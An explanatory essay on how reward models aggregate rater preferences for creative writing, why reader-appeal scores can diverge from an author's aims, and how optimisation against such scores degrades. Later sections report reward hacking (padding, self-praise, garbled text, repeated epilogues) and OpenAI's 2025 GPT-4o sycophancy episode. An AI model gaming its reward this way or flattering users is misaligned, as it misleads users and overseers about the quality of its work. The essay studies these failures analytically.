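The effect of the slight lean towards A depends on the steering method. If the language model writes A and B equally often, reinforcement learning with β = 1 would raise the probability of A from 50% to about 54%. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so with four drafts it would return A 94% of the time.

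Someone who knew which group a rater belonged to could predict that rater's choice with 92% accuracy on average. The pooled model always predicts A and is right 54% of the time. A developer who saw only the model's accuracy might conclude that raters choose between the openings nearly at random, when almost every rater has a firm opinion.

### The Borda count

With more than two drafts, pooling ratings follows a voting rule called the Borda count. In its usual form, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. A candidate's total is proportional to the share of voters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals.

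In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to pooled judgements ranks texts by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited judgements, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any text any score. In a small simulation, the fitted scores closely followed the Borda counts and differed from the average utility, which is how much raters value a text on average.

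Suppose a third opening, C, begins with a page about the weather. For simplicity, assume raters always pick the draft they rank higher. Of these raters, 60% rank the drafts A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Draft | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

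A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the rule, which can pass over an option that would beat every other one head to head. The model would rank A first without C, a page about the weather that no rater puts first. Including C therefore reverses the order of the two drafts the author is considering.

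*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change in how often raters see one response can reverse the order of two others. In its example, two equally large groups disagree about two responses, and a third response accounts for 2% of the texts that raters see. Raising that share to 4% reverses the order of the first two, and the reversal persists however many judgements the developer collects.

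In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Pooled training ranks medium summaries first, although long and short ones have higher average utility, a result they call mediocrity promotion. With their numbers, medium summaries lead by only about 0.013 points in the fitted reward, so a KL-penalised model would barely move at β = 1. Best-of-n would still strongly favour medium summaries, returning one 80% of the time if it chose from four drafts and the three lengths were equally likely.

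Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A falsely said they preferred the weather to B, the table laid for one, B's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to act on it, but people rating a product they use themselves might.

These results describe an ideal case. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes, an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous range of texts and changes as developers collect data. A real reward model must also score texts that nobody compared. Training pushes the model towards the scores the theorem describes, but its actual scores may differ.

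### What no single score can recover

A single set of scores often can't even reproduce the pooled choices. Suppose half the raters favour A over B by 2 and B over C by 2, and therefore A over C by 4. The other half have no preference and choose at random. Across all raters, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. To match both rates, the scores need a gap of 0.80 between A and B and another 0.80 between B and C. The total gap of 1.60 predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the actual rate is 74%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters, so training produces a compromise among the observed rates.

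They also ask which way of combining the groups' scores makes a sensible target. One appealing rule, ranking each text by its score from the group that likes it least, has no definite answer because the data fix only the differences between scores within a group. Suppose the larger group in the example of the two openings gives A 2 and B 0, and the smaller group gives A 0 and B 4. The lowest scores are 0 and 0, a tie. Adding 10 to both of the smaller group's scores changes none of its choices, but the lowest scores become 2 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. Adding 10 to both of the larger group's scores instead makes the lowest scores 0 for A and 4 for B, so B wins.

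Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a combination avoids this problem only if it is a weighted sum of the groups' scores, possibly plus a constant. Weighting everyone equally gives the average utility, which they treat as the natural choice.

But pooled data don't reveal the average utility. Imagine a second population in which every rater favours A by 0.14. These raters also choose A 53.6% of the time, so their anonymous judgements match those of the divided population. Yet the average utility favours A in this population and B in the divided one. No training method can use this data to distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this result for raters who always choose consistently, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous link between score gaps and choices.

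It isn't obvious that a developer should want the average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. A model trained on pooled ratings would leave the grants out, while one that maximised average utility would mention them, because they matter so much to the students who need them. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For a public service, which rule to use is a question of fairness. An author choosing an opening for her own story doesn't need to settle it, because she wants the model to follow her own preference, and both rules combine other people's preferences.

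### Noise and taste

Raters in the divided population disagree because they want different things, while raters in the uniform population share a very slight preference and choose almost at random. In either population, two raters agree about 50% of the time, so an agreement rate can't distinguish differing preferences from noise.

Asking each rater the same question twice would distinguish the two populations, provided the raters don't simply remember their first answer. People in the divided population would repeat their choice 86% of the time, compared with 50% in the uniform one. Developers therefore need to know which judgements came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that even two linked judgements per rater are enough to partly correct pooled training.

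Pooling works well when the disagreement is noise. If everyone favours A by 1 point, a single judgement favours A 73% of the time, and the majority of three judgements does so 82% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if each text's utility varies around its average in the same random way, and the variation isn't too unusual, pooling ranks texts by their average utility. This condition fails when tastes vary more for some texts than for others. For example, raters may largely agree about the grammar of an opening but disagree sharply about whether a table laid for one is moving or pretentious.

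Raters can also disagree because they were given different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness half did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both halves did so 25% of the time, which matches neither set of instructions.

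To detect such conflicts, they trained reward models that output a range of scores for each text instead of one. In one version, the texts accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. A developer can tell from a wide range that something is missing from the input, but not whether the cause is a rater's taste, a different instruction or inconsistency.

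### The case for pooling

People share much of their judgement about a text, and a model trained on pooled ratings can learn that part from people other than the author. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by dividing their contractors into five groups, training reward models on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. Contractors who had not been screened also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had trained it.

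There is also a practical argument for pooling ratings. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between bias and variance. A pooled model is biased when people differ, but a model fitted to one person has so little data that its estimates depend heavily on which comparisons were in it. An author who has made ten choices may get better predictions from a model trained on many people with somewhat different tastes than from one trained on her ten choices alone. Before she has made any choices, only other people's ratings are available.

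The evidence from InstructGPT is limited, though, because the held-out raters in its five-group test had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions as the other raters. They were also judging responses to other people's prompts, so the test measured agreement between raters, not agreement with the people who wrote the prompts.

An accuracy of 70% also may not show which kinds of pairs a model gets right. Suppose that in 40% of pairs, everyone agrees which text is better because the other is incoherent or ignores the request. In the other 60%, people are evenly split by taste. A pooled model that gets every easy pair right and does no better than chance on the rest will score 70%. An author could use it to throw out bad drafts, but not to choose between two good ones.

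## Do scores of reader appeal measure what a writer is trying to do?

The ratings discussed so far come mostly from people judging a chatbot's answers to everyday requests. Researchers have also tested reward models on stories, poems and other imaginative writing, using labels from Reddit voters, students, trained annotators and professional writers. Many of these labels measure appeal, meaning how much readers like a text, through votes, ratings or continued use. In these tests, researchers never asked authors what they wanted their texts to do.

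### Votes on Reddit stories

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post story prompts, others answer with stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turned these votes into preference pairs. Each pair contains two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as preferred.

A story also collects votes simply by being online longer, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner appeared later than the loser. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The winner was still the longer story in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later stories. (The test file repeats some comparisons, according to *EnGRICH* (2026), so it has fewer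 distinct pairs than that.)

The filters made a difference. A small model trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test, despite having many more examples. Another, trained without length balancing, levelled off at 70% and usually scored the longer story much higher.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained on the votes, agreed with the voters on 73% of the test pairs. Reward models trained on the votes reached 78%, whether they gave each story a score or answered A or B. Training a model to write out its reasoning before it answered lowered agreement to 72%. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a newer generative model, apparently on the same test, since the paper reports the same result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

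These are good results for predicting which story the forum will vote for. In three of the six sets of instructions for the untrained judges, Fein and colleagues ask for that prediction rather than for the better story. One set lists "clever twists or satisfying conclusions" among the things Reddit users reward, but the writer of the sisters' story wants an unsatisfying conclusion.

To find out what voters preferred, the researchers fitted a simple model to 32 automatically extracted features of the pairs, and it predicted the winner 61.2% of the time. Warm depictions of close family relationships were associated with winning, and vivid depictions of pain, illness or death were slightly associated with losing. The strongest predictor was first-person narration that stays fixed on the narrator, which was associated with losing. These are only correlations, and a language model wrote the descriptions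 of the features. The researchers also read 50 pairs. Winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. Many losers felt dry, and some were hard to finish because of a confusing plot, strange diction or too many characters. The invented scores in the sisters example, which rank the twist first, the warm reunion second and the withheld reunion last, are therefore at least plausible for this forum.

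In one published pair, however, voters favored the story that served the prompt's stated aim. The prompt was "Make me cry in two sentences", and they preferred a story about a grieving man to one in which the narrator happily reunites with a first love.

Fein and colleagues then checked whether their reward model's scores carried over to new stories. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 online workers to choose between the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. The workers chose the higher-scoring one 56.4% of the time. The researchers count this as confirmation, but the effect is weak. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a gap of only 0.26 points between the best and worst of 64 stories.

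### Human and machine prose

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, ask reward models to pick the best of four stories, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Their test, StoryRMB, has 1,133 such sets. In 509 of them, one story is by a human and three are by language models. The researchers presumed that the human story was the best, asked students of English to confirm it, and dropped the doubtful cases. In the other 624 sets, language models wrote all four stories. Four more language models scored the stories, and students checked the resulting rankings, or made their own where the models strongly disagreed.

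GPT-4o, used as a prompted judge, did best among existing models at 66.3%. The best existing scalar model got 49.7%, and several scored below 25%. Xia and colleagues found that existing models do much worse when the right answer is a human-written story. One common method of scoring stories with a language model picked the right story in 94% of the sets with only machine-written stories, but in only 54% of the sets that also included human-written ones. The 94% is probably too high, because language models had helped to decide the right answers in those sets.

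To correct this, the researchers trained their own model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. In about 30,000 of them, the rejected text is a human-written story that the researchers had a language model make worse, for instance by changing the ending. Another 6,000 or so use readership figures from Douban, a Chinese website. The better of StoryReward's two versions reached 75.0%.

The reward model may have learned partly to recognise human prose. An early version, trained only on comparisons between human and machine-written stories, had less than 30% accuracy, and Xia and colleagues suspect that it had picked up superficial marks of human writing. The stories that the final version selects have more extreme variation in sentence length than the reference stories, and the researchers warn that the model may be using this variation as a sign of quality.

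### Pairs matched for correctness

Ordinary preference pairs often contain an easy clue, such as a factual error in one of the texts. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these clues in *Beyond Correctness*. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and advertising. Language models wrote all the texts. An automatic filter removed those with serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair went into the test if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least 1.

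Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, and 14 prompted language models averaged 53.9%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative reward model that reasons before judging, scored 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. Ying and colleagues report the 81.8% as the result for generative reward models as a group, but the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Averaged over all three models and both languages, the same way the scalar average was calculated, the generative models score about 65%. This reduces their advantage over the scalar models from 29 points to 12. The scalar average is also uncertain, because two of the four models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

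Ying and colleagues emphasize how much each model's accuracy varies by genre. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 65.5% on English role-play to 92.0% on English poetry. A scalar model, AceMath-7B, got 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-play. Some of this variation is probably chance. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the genre had only 11 pairs and that AceMath-7B got two of them right. Random guessing would produce a score that low about 3% of the time, so a few such scores are to be expected from 21 models tested on eight genres in two languages.

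The low scalar average is harder to dismiss, because the annotators generally saw a clear difference between the paired texts. In English, they gave the preferred texts 2.9 on average and the rejected ones 1.6. Reward models do much better on RewardBench, a general test that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions, where they reach 95%. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models have mostly learned to detect errors. If so, they resemble the pooled model imagined earlier, which gets the easy pairs right and performs at chance on the rest.

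The matching is incomplete, though. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, with medians of 962 and 792. A model could gain some accuracy just by picking the longer text, which makes 52.7% look worse.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared scalar and generative models more directly by training both from the same base model. On 500 pairs that professional screenwriters had judged, the scalar model scored 54.1% and the generative model 68.3%. Claude 4 Sonnet, without special training, scored 62.0%. These results weaken the case for choosing a scalar model for fiction, which rested on the *RMGAP* test. LitBench found almost no difference between the two types, so the choice may matter less than where the labels come from.

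The model in *Rewarding Creativity* also takes more than a prompt as input, including character profiles, the plot so far, and an outline of the events and goals of the next passage. This is closer to what an author would want a judge to know. The labels are still based on the screenwriters' taste, and Li and colleagues say that their model reflects the preferences of its particular annotators.

### What professional writers change

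Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained their Writing Quality Reward Models on paragraphs revised by skilled writers, whom the paper describes as experts and, elsewhere, as students on graduate writing programmes. These writers edited 1,282 machine-written paragraphs to fix faults such as clichés, ornate phrasing and needless explanation. The edited version of each paragraph counts as the better one, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. The researchers used 1,000 of these paragraphs for training.

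The models were tested on 4,729 pairs from five datasets. Experts judged the pairs in four of the datasets, and visitors to a chatbot comparison site judged those in the fifth. The best of the new models averaged 74.3%. The best general-purpose language model, o3, averaged 64.3%, and GPT-4o averaged 40.9%.

The new model gets part of that 74.3% by telling human prose from machine prose. One dataset always pairs the two, and the model got 99.8% of it right. Without this dataset, its average falls to 67.9%. A commercial detector of machine-written text, which was not trained to judge literary quality, got 100% on the same pairs. GPT-4o chose the human text in only 7.5% of them, which is much stronger evidence of a bias towards machine prose than anything in StoryRMB.

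Nine professional writers then ranked sets of three machine-written drafts. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring draft only 55% of the time when two scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than 3 points apart. The scores therefore help predict a professional's preference when the gap is large, but help very little when it is small.

### Why the results differ

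Fein and colleagues ran their Reddit-trained model on the same five datasets, so its results can be compared with those of the model Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on edits. Guessing would score 50% in every row.

| Pairs in the test | Model trained on Reddit votes | Model trained on writers' edits |
|---|---|---|
| An award-winning author and a student imitating that author | 66.8% | 67.3% |
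| A machine draft and a writer's edit of it | 47.8% | 72.6% |
| Human and machine passages | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| Long stories, some human and some machine-written | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| Chatbot answers that site visitors compared | 53.8% | 51.0% |

The two models did equally well when humans wrote both texts, so Reddit voters and literary professionals seem to share some idea of good prose, and a model can learn part of it from either group's labels. This did not help the Reddit-trained model on the edited drafts, perhaps because votes between amateur human stories contain little information about the faults typical of machine prose. The difference between the columns may therefore come as much from the texts in the training data as from the taste of the people who judged them.

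The last row is ambiguous in another way. Lay readers may want something different from what professionals want, or single votes by site visitors may be too noisy to predict. No model in the comparison did better than 59.6% on these pairs, which favours the second explanation. Lay judgement can be easier to predict, as the 78% on LitBench shows, but each story there had at least 10 votes, and the researchers had removed the close contests.

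The edit-trained model scored 24.0% on StoryRMB, no better than guessing. This is puzzling because nearly half the right answers were human-written stories. It was trained on paragraphs of at most 400 words, but length can't fully explain the low score, since the model did well on stories of 1,500 to 3,000 words.

Votes also reflect things unrelated to the text. Fein and colleagues mention the time of posting, social dynamics and the writer's reputation. Their filters reduce the effect of timing but not of reputation. Expert labels don't depend on popularity, but they bring in the standards of a profession. The criteria in the WritingPreferenceBench guidelines include whether a narrative has a clear beginning, development, climax and conclusion, and whether its expression is "clear and unambiguous". These are reasonable defaults, but writers sometimes break them on purpose and still produce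 good stories.

Chakrabarty and colleagues openly built such a standard into their model. For a later version, they added paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and paragraphs from literary magazines, each scored 7.5. This version gave passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and gave passages that language models wrote from short prompts medians between 4.8 and 6.6. The researchers read this gap as evidence of how far machine writing lags behind. But the gap partly reflects their earlier decision to give award-winning prose the top score.

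### Appeal measured by use

A developer can also record whether people keep using the product instead of asking judges for ratings. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues did this at Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They derived labels automatically from users' interactions, trained a reward model on them, and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In trials on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer. For a chatbot based on GPT-J, a small language model, user retention rose by more than 30%.

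This shows that such a score can change behaviour, but not that the users got more of what they wanted, because Irvine and colleagues also measured success by engagement. Someone who wants company may want a longer conversation. An author who goes through 20 rounds of revision may be enjoying herself, or she may be unable to get the ending she asked for, in which case a tool that produced it in the first draft would have shortened the conversation.

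Direct feedback from users has a similar weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found it so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

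Unlike most ratings, a thumbs-up comes from the person who asked for the text, but it can still fail to measure what she was trying to do. An author who shows a chatbot her draft to find its faults may enjoy being told it has none and give that reply a thumbs-up.

### When success costs votes

If the sisters' story works as its author intends, readers reach the last page expecting the reunion, don't get it, and feel cheated. Some of them vote for a warmer story. Their disappointment is evidence that she achieved her aim, but it counts against her story in the votes. A reward model trained on such votes would give her ending a lower score the better it worked.

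This argument has limits, because an unpleasant feeling can be very appealing. People who like horror vote for stories that frighten them, and the voters in the two-sentence contest rewarded the one about grief. The conflict arises only when achieving the effect lowers approval among the people whose reactions the developer records. Some readers will admire the withheld reunion because it hurts, and whether they outnumber the disappointed ones depends on the audience. LitBench gives a little evidence that they might not, since its votes slightly favored family warmth and slightly disfavored vivid pain.

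An author may also want a small audience. If 300 readers mildly like one story and 50 love another, the first gets more votes, because votes, like raters' choices, are a poor measure of how strong a preference is. An author writing for those 50 has succeeded, but a reward model trained on the votes would learn to score the first story higher. If nine readers, rather than 50, had loved her story, LitBench would have excluded it for having too few votes.

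Scores of reader appeal can also penalize difficulty that an author intended. Many of the features that Fein and colleagues noticed in losing stories, such as a confusing plot or strange diction, are usually faults, but an author can also choose them for a reason, and the vote count is the same either way. Machine judges have the same problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues show a language model comparing a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in 2022, with its own version of the scene. The model rated its own version higher, citing that version's emotional depth and the literalness of Ernaux's descriptions. Ernaux is known for deliberately flat prose, so the model marked her down for something she was trying to do.

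How much this matters depends on how often an author's aim reverses the crowd's order. Take a model that predicts the crowd's choice 78% of the time, and suppose that the author disagrees with the crowd on a share d of pairs. If the model's errors are equally common on every kind of pair, it picks her choice with probability

0.78 × (1 − d) + 0.22 × d

If she disagrees with the raters on 10% of pairs, the model's accuracy for her is 72%. At 30% it is 61%, and at 50% the model does no better than chance. None of the tests measures d, because none includes the author's own choices. It probably varies a great deal, and may be small for sentences and large for endings, so a model could predict most of her choices correctly and still miss the one she cares about most.

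*RMGAP* comes closest to testing a writer's aims, because it keeps the texts the same and changes the request. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, and each response has three differently worded prompts that call for it. A model that ignored the request and judged only general appeal would be right half the time. The best model was right about 70% of the time, which shows that stating the aim helps, though not reliably. But the test covers only aims that the prompt states.

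### When appeal is the right target

Many authors want to please readers, and that is a legitimate aim. Someone writing a wedding speech, a marketing email or a weekly serial may judge her work by how people respond. If they prefer a different version than she does, she may decide that they are right.

There is also a respectable theory that creative value consists in the response of others. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) takes it from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who calls a domain creative when its field (people such as editors, juries and voters) decides what its products are worth. The paper uses this idea to assemble a dataset of 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts. An author who wants a magazine to accept her story has good reason to care what its editors have chosen before. But the theory is about which works a field comes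 to value. It doesn't follow that every author is trying to write such a work, or that an author should give up her ending because the field would prefer another.

Appeal is the right target when an author wants the approval of certain readers and will let their reaction decide whether the writing succeeds. But the score has to come from readers like the ones she wants to reach. A model trained on LitBench suits someone who wants to win votes on r/WritingPrompts, but it predicts the reactions of the wrong audience for someone writing for children or for readers of literary magazines. The score also has to measure the reaction the author wants. A marketing email that raters enjoy may sell fewer backpacks than a dull one that states the price, and people may later regret a story that kept them reading late into the night. These points leave aside what happens when a system optimizes heavily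 for the score.

An author with an unpopular aim can still use appeal scores for part of the work. Suppose she has decided that the sisters in her story will not meet, and she has five drafts that all keep them apart but differ in dialogue and pacing. She probably has no objection to livelier dialogue, so readers' taste may be a fair guide to her own in choosing among these drafts. But if the drafts also include one with a warm reunion, a high score for it shows only that readers like reunions, which her ending already relies on for its effect.

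## What happens when text is selected or trained to raise the score?

In most of the tests described so far, reward models judged texts that nobody had chosen for their scores. When a system instead searches for high-scoring texts, it finds good ones but also ones that the reward model overrates. The harder it searches, the larger the share of top-scoring texts that are overrated.

A reward model's score can misrepresent an author's intentions in two ways. The score may differ from the raters' judgement because the model learned from limited data and makes mistakes (the score–rater gap), and the raters' judgement may differ from the author's (the rater–author gap). Suppose the model gives a high score to a last scene with three epilogues because longer scenes usually won in its training data, although the raters would find this one tedious. Enough further ratings would correct that mistake.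 But if the raters want the sisters to meet and the author doesn't, further ratings from the same people would only help the model predict the raters' wish more accurately.

### A reward model in place of people

The founding study of overoptimisation, by Gao and colleagues, examined the gap between a reward model's scores and raters' judgements. Measuring this gap with people would have required new ratings of a great many texts at every strength of steering, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of texts, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the comparisons. They then used a proxy to steer a language model and scored the resulting texts with the gold model.

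At first both scores rose. With more steering, the proxy's score went on rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. The gold score, measured from the unsteered model's average, followed a simple curve for each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence,

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient in the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the text improves at first, and β sets how soon the improvement wears off.

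For best-of-n, the gold score reaches its maximum of α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β), where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero. At twice that distance the gold score is back to zero, and the selected text is on average no better than a single random draft. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1, at d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 drafts. Sixteen drafts already give a gold score of 0.90. The score falls to 0.75 at 22,000 drafts and to zero at some 24 million. Reinforcement learning increases d much faster. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

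They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from steering but did not overoptimise more.

By design, the experiment has no gap between the raters' judgements and the author's intentions, because the same gold model supplies the labels and defines success. Gao and colleagues call this the experiment's main limitation, and note that a mismatch between labels and what people intend would be another source of overoptimisation.

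### What it looks like in stories

*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that language models trained to write for a reward model learn to write too much and to append explanations or praise of their own work. In one model trained against a scalar reward model, the added explanations averaged 22% of the average response length. The figure was 4% for a model trained with the paper's own method, which uses a generative reward model.

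*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) documents the decline in stages, because its method adds penalties during training for faults in high-scoring texts. In training on creative writing, it added a penalty at step 10 for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself (one character says "I want to die" and is told "You are dead"). At step 15 it added one for garbled fragments, including stray Chinese characters in the middle of English sentences. At step 25 it added one for stories of well over 2,000 words with epilogues tacked on. A later penalty again targets length, in stories of more than 2,500 words that continue through one coda after another.

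Hardly any rater would prefer garbled sentences, so these faults are part of the gap between the score and raters' preferences. An author could reject such a story at a glance. But the epilogues came back, which suggests that penalizing a fault doesn't reliably remove it.

### How much do more ratings help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied this question using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for any n.

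That peak closely followed the form

peak gain = a + b√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation between models. A straight line in M accounted for only 57.1%.

This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons would raise it to 3.65.

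The theory behind the formula starts from a simplified world in which every text has its own value, drawn independently from a normal distribution (the bell curve). M comparisons involve at most 2M texts and carry no information about any others. So the best anyone can do is to find the best text among those 2M that suits the prompt, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N). The full limit on the gain is

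gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of the gold scores, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of texts that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With little data, allowing more divergence adds nothing to what the system can achieve and may lead to overoptimisation.

Real reward models learn about texts that nobody compared, so the proof describes a cruder learner than the ones in the experiment. The exact formula for the growth is also less certain than the fact that it is slow. A formula using log M without the square root fits the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels contain random errors. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished answers rather than training a language model, and they used no human labels. Only eight of their test prompts were for creative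 writing. In the one creative example whose gold scores they plotted, the scores had a long tail of bad answers and a short tail of good ones, so the best answers offer less improvement than they would under a normal distribution.

### A score that partly agrees with the author

None of these experiments includes an author, but a small statistical model can show how the rater–author gap affects best-of-n. In the model, each draft has a value to the author and a score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. A standard deviation is a unit of spread, and about two-thirds of drafts in a normal distribution lie within one of the average. The model assumes that value and score are jointly normal with a correlation of r, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if the score carries no information about the value.

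On average, a draft's value to her is then r times its score. Best-of-n keeps the highest score, so

expected gain = r × (expected maximum of n normal draws)

The expected maximum is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. At r = 0.3, the author gains 0.53 standard deviations by taking the highest-scoring of 16 drafts and 0.97 by taking the highest-scoring of 1,000. If she reads 4 drafts herself and picks the one she values most, she gains 1.03. Selecting by score would take about 2,000 drafts to match that.

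In this model, a correlation r of 0.3 means that the score favours the draft she prefers in 60% of pairs, because that share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. The earlier arithmetic gave about the same share for an author who disagrees with the crowd on 30% of pairs, so 0.3 seems a fair value to assume. A reward model that picked her preferred draft 70% of the time would have a correlation of 0.59. Taking its highest-scoring draft of 16 would gain her an average of 1.04 standard deviations, about as much as choosing perfectly among 4.

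Individual results also vary a lot by chance around these averages. At r = 0.3, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts is worse than her average draft about 29% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is worse about 16% of the time.

To include both gaps in the model, suppose the score correlates at 0.75 with the raters' judgement, and the raters' judgement correlates at 0.4 with the author's. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to the author's tastes, the score's correlation with the author's judgement is the product, 0.3. A reward model that learned the raters' judgement perfectly would raise this correlation to 0.4, and the gain from 16 drafts would rise from 0.53 to 0.71. More ratings from the same pool could not raise the correlation further. If the author wants what the raters dislike, the correlation is negative, and every extra draft makes the expected result worse.

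She can use both the score and her own judgment. If the system cuts 16 drafts to the 4 with the highest scores and she picks among those, her expected gain is about 1.35. That is more than she would gain by reading 4 random drafts, but less than the 1.77 she would gain by reading all 16. These figures assume that she judges without error. If she is tired and her verdicts correlate at only 0.8 with her considered view, choosing among 4 random drafts gains her 0.82, which is still more than she would gain by picking the highest-scoring of 16 drafts without reading them.

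### When the highest scores mislead

The calculation assumes that the drafts are independent and that the relation between score and value is the same at the top of the range as in the middle. If both assumptions hold, more drafts help whenever r is positive. Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors therefore can't explain the fall in their gold scores. They attribute the fall mainly to texts becoming less like those the proxy learned from, as in the example of the three epilogues.

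Two simple changes to the model show how much this matters. In the first, the correlation stays at 0.3, except that one draft in 1,000 gets the top score because of a flaw and has only average value to the author. In the second, value rises with score up to 2 standard deviations above average, then falls at the same rate.

| Drafts | Gain with a steady correlation of 0.3 | Gain with one freak score in 1,000 | Gain if the relation reverses at 2 |
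|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 150 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart with 4 drafts. But in both altered cases, the author gets less from 1,000 drafts than from 16. So a test on a few drafts gives little warning of what a long search will do.

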